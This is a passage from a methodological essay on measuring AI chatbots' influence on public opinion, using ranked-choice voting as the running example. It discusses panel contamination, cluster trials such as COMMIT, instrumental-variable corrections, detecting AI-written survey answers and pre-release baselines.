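A κ well below 1 was easier to defend when chatbots were new and their ideas spread mainly through a few users' conversations. It is hard to defend once newspapers, schools and employers pass AI-shaped ideas to users and non-users alike. Researchers could still assume a low κ for a new argument that they had given to randomly chosen users a few weeks earlier, because it would have had little time to spread. The result would describe the effect of that argument, not the effect of years of AI influence.

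Wei's limit on drift requires several years of answers to the same question from before chatbots, with the people who later used chatbots separated from those who did not. Long-running studies that interview the same people repeatedly may have such records. Ordinary opinion polls recruit new respondents each time, so they usually cannot show who later used chatbots.

Forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look. Suppose unpredictable events shift the national average by about 2 points in a typical year, and that these shifts accumulate at random. One year ahead, a forecast of 50 has a 95% range of about 46 to 54. Four years ahead, the range is about 42 to 58, which puts the effect between 4 and 20 and contamination between −3 and 13. These ranges assume that the years since chatbots appeared were otherwise as eventful as the years before. A single disputed election under ranked-choice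 voting could make that assumption false.

Basic values, such as how much people care about loyalty or personal freedom, may change more slowly than opinions on policy. If the typical yearly shift were half a point, the range after four years would be only about 2 points either side of the forecast. Comparison with the forecast could then reveal a 5-point change in a value, but it would not show that AI caused the change.

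Researchers can also bound the effect by combining a forecast with the panel. If baselines are equal and both the effect and the contamination are positive, the panel's gap of 7 is the lower limit for the effect on users, and the four-year forecast gives an upper limit of 20. Neither limit requires a value of κ.

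## Keeping a panel separate, and what separation costs

Researchers can allow for a narrower range of effects when less AI influence reaches a comparison panel. They can try to keep that influence out by assigning whole towns to use or avoid a chatbot, by recruiting people who know few users, or by collecting answers before a system comes out. Each measure leaves some routes open, and most make the panel more expensive or less like the general population.

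### Assigning whole communities

Suppose a lottery gives everyone in one town access to a chatbot, while everyone in another town, where B lives, agrees to go without. B's neighbours and colleagues then abstain too, so B hears far fewer of the chatbot's arguments from them. If the school and the council also abstain, local institutions stop passing on AI influence. But national newspapers and ministries still reach both towns, and B can still phone a cousin elsewhere who uses a chatbot.

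Medical researchers call this cluster randomisation. Unlike a saturation design, it treats all of a town or none of it. They often choose it to prevent contamination, which occurs when people in the control group receive the treatment. A panel member who opens a chatbot is an example. Magill, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, examined 234 mental health trials. In the 23 trials that counted how many control participants had received the treatment, the median share who had was 13%, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5% to 33%. The review found little sign that effects were larger in cluster trials than in trials that randomised individuals.

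When contamination is modest, researchers may do better to randomise individuals and recruit more of them, as Torgerson (2001) argues in *Contamination in trials*. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. If contamination removes a fraction c of the effect, the sample must be 1/(1 − c)² times as large, or about 2.04 times at c = 0.3.

Cluster randomisation also requires more people, because neighbours tend to resemble one another. If researchers survey k people in each community, and a share I of the variation in answers lies between communities, the sample must be 1 + I(k − 1) times as large. With 50 people per community and I = 0.02, it must be 1.98 times as large, so the two designs need about the same number of people when contamination removes 30% of the effect. The last column of the table gives the value of I above which the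 cluster trial needs more people, assuming it removes all contamination.

| Share of the effect lost, c | Sample needed with individual randomisation | Break-even I, with 50 people per community |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.23 times | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 1.56 times | 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 2.04 times | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 times | 0.061 |
| 0.7 | 11.11 times | 0.206 |

Torgerson applies the argument to a trial of counselling for people at risk of heart disease. To detect a fall in smoking from 50% to 41%, the trial would have needed 1,282 people with individual randomisation, but its cluster design required 2,000. If the researchers had randomised 2,000 individuals instead, they could have detected a fall of 7 percentage points, enough to allow for 20% contamination.

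In the running example, the chatbot raises users' support by 12 points, but the gap between users and the panel is only 7. This makes c 0.42, so an individually randomised trial needs 2.9 times the sample. If 5% of the variation lies between towns, a cluster trial with 50 people per town needs 3.5 times the sample. AI-shaped news would still narrow the cluster trial's gap by 2 points, which raises its requirement to about 5 times.

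Cluster trials can also recruit different kinds of people to each group. In the counselling trial, nearly twice as many people joined the control group as the counselling group, and those who joined for counselling were less likely to smoke to begin with. In an AI study, people who depend on chatbots might refuse to take part once they learned that their town had to give them up. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) therefore advises recruiting people before the lottery wherever possible. It considers this bias worse than contamination, because contamination predictably shrinks the effect while recruitment bias can push it either way. Contamination is predictable in this way when control participants receive the treatment itself, but when opinions spread between groups, it can also shift the effect in either direction.

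A larger sample does not remove the bias, as *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* points out. Torgerson's argument therefore applies to studies of whether a chatbot has any effect, but not to studies of how much AI has changed opinion. If the panel had moved as far as the users, c would be 1 and no sample would be large enough to detect the effect.

*Contamination in trials of educational interventions* reports simulations in which cluster trials were sometimes as biased as individually randomised ones, or more so, depending on when and how strongly contamination occurred. A pilot study can help researchers choose a design. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes a school trial of a lesson and text messages about toothbrushing. The researchers first randomised year groups within schools, which required fewer schools, but kept the option of randomising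 whole schools in the main trial. An AI study could start the same way and check how often pupils without access to the chatbot repeated its arguments.

### The comparison towns in the COMMIT smoking trial

The Community Intervention Trial for Smoking Cessation (COMMIT) shows how much can change in communities that researchers have tried to keep separate. Lynn and Thompson describe its design in *Community Intervention Trial for Smoking Cessation*. The researchers chose 11 pairs of similar communities in the United States and Canada, with the two in each pair some distance apart to prevent contamination. They then chose one community in each pair by lottery to receive a four-year campaign through doctors, workplaces, schools and local media. They hoped the share of heavy smokers who quit would be at least 10 percentage points higher with the campaign, for example 25% compared with 15%.

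Glynn, Shopland and colleagues (1995), in *Community intervention trial for smoking cessation (COMMIT)*, followed 10,019 heavy smokers and 10,328 lighter smokers.

| | Quit with the campaign | Quit in comparison communities |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy smokers | 18.0% | 18.7% |
| Lighter smokers | 30.6% | 27.5% |

The campaign made no detectable difference to heavy smokers and a small one to lighter smokers. Shopland, Burns and colleagues report in *Smoking Control and the COMMIT Experience* that more smokers than expected quit in both sets of communities, and they credit national efforts against smoking. But the quit rate in the campaign towns was well below 25%, so the campaign itself may have been too weak to help heavy smokers.

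Bauman, Suchindran and Murray (1999), in *The Paucity of Effects in Community Trials*, found larger effects in pairs where smoking had fallen little in the comparison community, and concluded that the national decline had masked the campaign's effect. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because a campaign looks better whenever smoking happens to fall little in the comparison town. The problem extends beyond COMMIT. Merzel and D'Afflitti (2003) reviewed 32 community programmes in *Reconsidering community-based health promotion* and listed such background trends among the reasons for disappointing results.

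The quit rates alone cannot show whether the campaign also reached the comparison towns. If it did not, subtracting those towns' quit rate was correct, because the researchers wanted to know what a local campaign added to the national trend. In a similar trial of AI, subtracting the comparison towns' change would also remove AI's contribution to the national trend, however far apart the towns were.

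### Fewer ties, less reading and shorter studies

Researchers can reduce contact between the groups by leaving a gap between them. *Promoting smoking cessation in Bangladeshi and Pakistani male adults* describes a plan for a trial in Birmingham that sent outreach workers into some areas but not others. The researchers planned to choose areas where people tended to live and work, and to surround them with buffer zones that took no part. This meant leaving out large areas that could otherwise have joined. They also planned to track use of stop-smoking services in distant parts of the city, to see whether the control areas had changed in ways those parts had not.

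Researchers could also recruit people who have few ties to chatbot users, such as retired villagers or members of a religious community that avoids the internet. These people would hear few of the chatbot's arguments in conversation, but they may still read AI-shaped news and live under AI-influenced rules. They probably also differ from users in ways that affect their opinions. Suppose contamination raises the villagers' average by only 1 point, but their baseline without AI is 44 and the users' is 50. The villagers then average 45, and the gap is 62 − 45 = 17, which is 5 points too high. The gap with an ordinary panel was 7, which was 5 points too low, so isolating the panel changed the direction of the error but not its size.

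Limiting what panel members read blocks some of the AI influence that reaches them through media. They could agree to give up news sites, or read only books and newspapers published before chatbots. Filtering current news is less reliable, because detectors miss much of AI's influence on it. AI influence could still reach members through conversations with friends and through the council's changes to the voting rules.

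A short study gives users less time to pass on a new argument, but it misses the effects of months of use and cannot remove influence that arrived before it began. Researchers also cannot easily learn more from the same towns by having the exposed and unexposed ones swap roles. Hemming and Taljaard describe such swaps as the most efficient design for a fixed number of communities, but warn against them when the first treatment has lasting effects. That warning applies here because people who have heard a persuasive argument do not forget it when their chatbot access ends.

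### When panel members use AI themselves

Panel members may also use AI in daily life, which exposes them directly. If they use it to fill in the questionnaire, researchers record a model's answers as the panel's opinions. Suppose one member in ten uses a model to answer, and the model's answers average 70 where the members' own would have averaged 55. The panel's average then rises from 55 to 56.5, although nobody has changed their mind.

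Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for AI-written answers in a survey about drones and privacy. In July and August 2025, they recruited 250 Americans through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, websites that pay people to take part in studies. They flagged participants as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI, both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or pasted text at least once per open-ended question. In the standard survey, these rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The researchers had no independent proof of who had used AI.

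Politely asking participants not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin's rules for detecting AI use flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked and four of the 50 who were not, though a difference that small could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Asking people afterwards is unreliable, because everyone on Prolific denied using AI, including those the rules had flagged.

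Since then, AI agents that can complete a whole survey have become widely available. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had agents imitate real respondents in three surveys, and existing detectors did little better than chance at spotting them. Their own method looks for patterns across a person's answers, such as unusually even lengths and few skipped questions. Set to wrongly flag 5% of human respondents, it caught 27.7% of the agents on average, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. In a panel of 1,000 where 100 members used such an agent, it would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag about 45 of the other 900.

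Researchers disagree about how serious a threat AI respondents pose to online surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that evaded detection, and concluded that a coherent answer no longer shows that a person gave it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that such warnings overstate the danger, though one of these researchers works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. A researcher reports in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that many apparent bots are people abroad who fill in surveys for money.

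In a long-running panel, unlike a one-off online survey, researchers can get to know the members and interview them in person. That makes it hard for a model to answer for them, but an interviewer cannot see whether a member asked a chatbot about elections the week before. Blocking software covers only the devices members install it on.

### Correcting for members who break the rules

If a lottery decided who should abstain, researchers can correct for members who used AI anyway. Suppose it offers half of the participants a chatbot account and asks the other half to abstain. In the first group 80% use a chatbot, and in the second 30% do so despite the request. The groups average 60 and 56. Comparing actual users with actual abstainers would bring back selection bias, so the researchers keep the groups as the lottery made them and calculate

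difference in average answers ÷ difference in the share using AI = (60 − 56) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3) = 8 points.

This instrumental-variable estimate uses the lottery as the instrument. It gives the effect on compliers, people who would use a chatbot if offered one and abstain if asked. It assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the lottery assigns, and that the lottery affects people's answers only through their own chatbot use. Hemming and Taljaard endorse estimating this effect when researchers can measure accurately who received the treatment. *Contamination in trials of educational interventions* reports simulations in which this estimate was less biased than comparing the groups as assigned.

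The second assumption fails if a person's lottery result also changes what their friends do. Suppose A wins an account and shows it to B, who starts using a chatbot and later repeats its arguments to A. If the offer also raises chatbot use among participants' closest friends by 25 percentage points, and a friend's use adds 4 points to a participant's support, the offer raises average support by another 0.25 × 4 = 1 point. The groups then differ by 5 points instead of 4, and the formula gives 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10. This overstates the effect of a person's own use by 2 points because it includes the friends' influence.

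Nibbering and Oosterveen (2025), in *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference*, show how to calculate a range for the effect in such cases. They assume that each person interacts with only a few known peers, and that an offer changes the peers' use only if it changes the person's own use. Someone who never uses the chatbot but gives the account to a sister would violate the second assumption. Their bounds also require, for example, that using the treatment does not lower the average outcome, which researchers could not assume for a chatbot that argues both sides.

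Even when the lottery doesn't change friends' habits, the correction accounts only for noncompliance and would miss any influence that had already reached both groups through friends and newspapers.

### An isolated panel may know too little

An isolated panel misses ordinary information as well as AI influence. Suppose several cities publish good results from ranked-choice elections, and news coverage of them would have raised average support from 50 to 54 even without AI. A panel that reads no news stays at 50. If AI users average 62, the researchers find a 12-point gap and attribute all of it to AI, including the 4 points that the news would have produced anyway.

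Isolation also makes the panel a weaker check on users' approval. Users may support ranked-choice voting because they know how elections held under it have gone. If panel members don't know those results, their disagreement is no evidence that the chatbot distorted users' judgement. The more thoroughly researchers isolate the panel, the less weight its judgement about events since then deserves.

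Researchers could give panel members a vetted briefing. The deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used as a benchmark supplied balanced material and access to experts, so this is practical. But whoever chooses which elections and objections to include has probably read AI-shaped articles or used a chatbot to look for material. Reviewers from opposing sides can remove obvious bias, but they are less likely to notice an assumption that both sides have absorbed from AI, which is the kind of influence the panel is supposed to reveal.

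Researchers could at least measure how much the briefing matters by having two teams write briefings independently and randomly assigning panel members to one or the other. If one half of the panel averages 58 and the other 51, the choice of author has made as much difference as the original 7-point gap between users and the panel. A third group without a briefing would be better for estimating the no-AI baseline, because most people in a world without AI would not have studied a balanced briefing. The briefed members are better suited to checking users' judgement.

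### Judgments recorded before a release

A system cannot influence answers that people gave before it came out. No other safeguard blocks every route of influence. The COMMIT researchers surveyed smoking in all 22 communities before the lottery, and Hemming and Taljaard recommend such baseline measurements because they make a trial's estimates more precise. Wang and colleagues used surveys from before 2020 to be sure that people had written the answers.

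Old answers record what people thought then, not what they would think now without AI. Forecasts can extend a trend, but old answers don't show how people would react to a new fact or answer a question that nobody had asked. A 2021 survey may show how many people supported ranked-choice voting, but not what they would have thought of a voting system that a chatbot proposed in 2026. Even for detecting AI answers, Wang and colleagues' method worked noticeably worse when its examples of human answers came from a different survey.

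Researchers can prepare for some new questions by asking people about trade-offs in advance. For example, they could ask whether people would support ranked-choice voting if it raised turnout but delayed results by a week, and whether they would give up quick results or a wider choice if they could not have both. They could also record people's reasons in their own words. If a new proposal later raised the same trade-off, these answers would suggest how people might have judged it. But someone would have to decide whether the new case resembled the old one, and by then that person would have been exposed to the new AI system.

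Recording answers now would still be worthwhile. A survey taken shortly before the next chatbot comes out would provide a baseline for measuring that chatbot's effect, although the answers would already reflect any changes caused by earlier chatbots.
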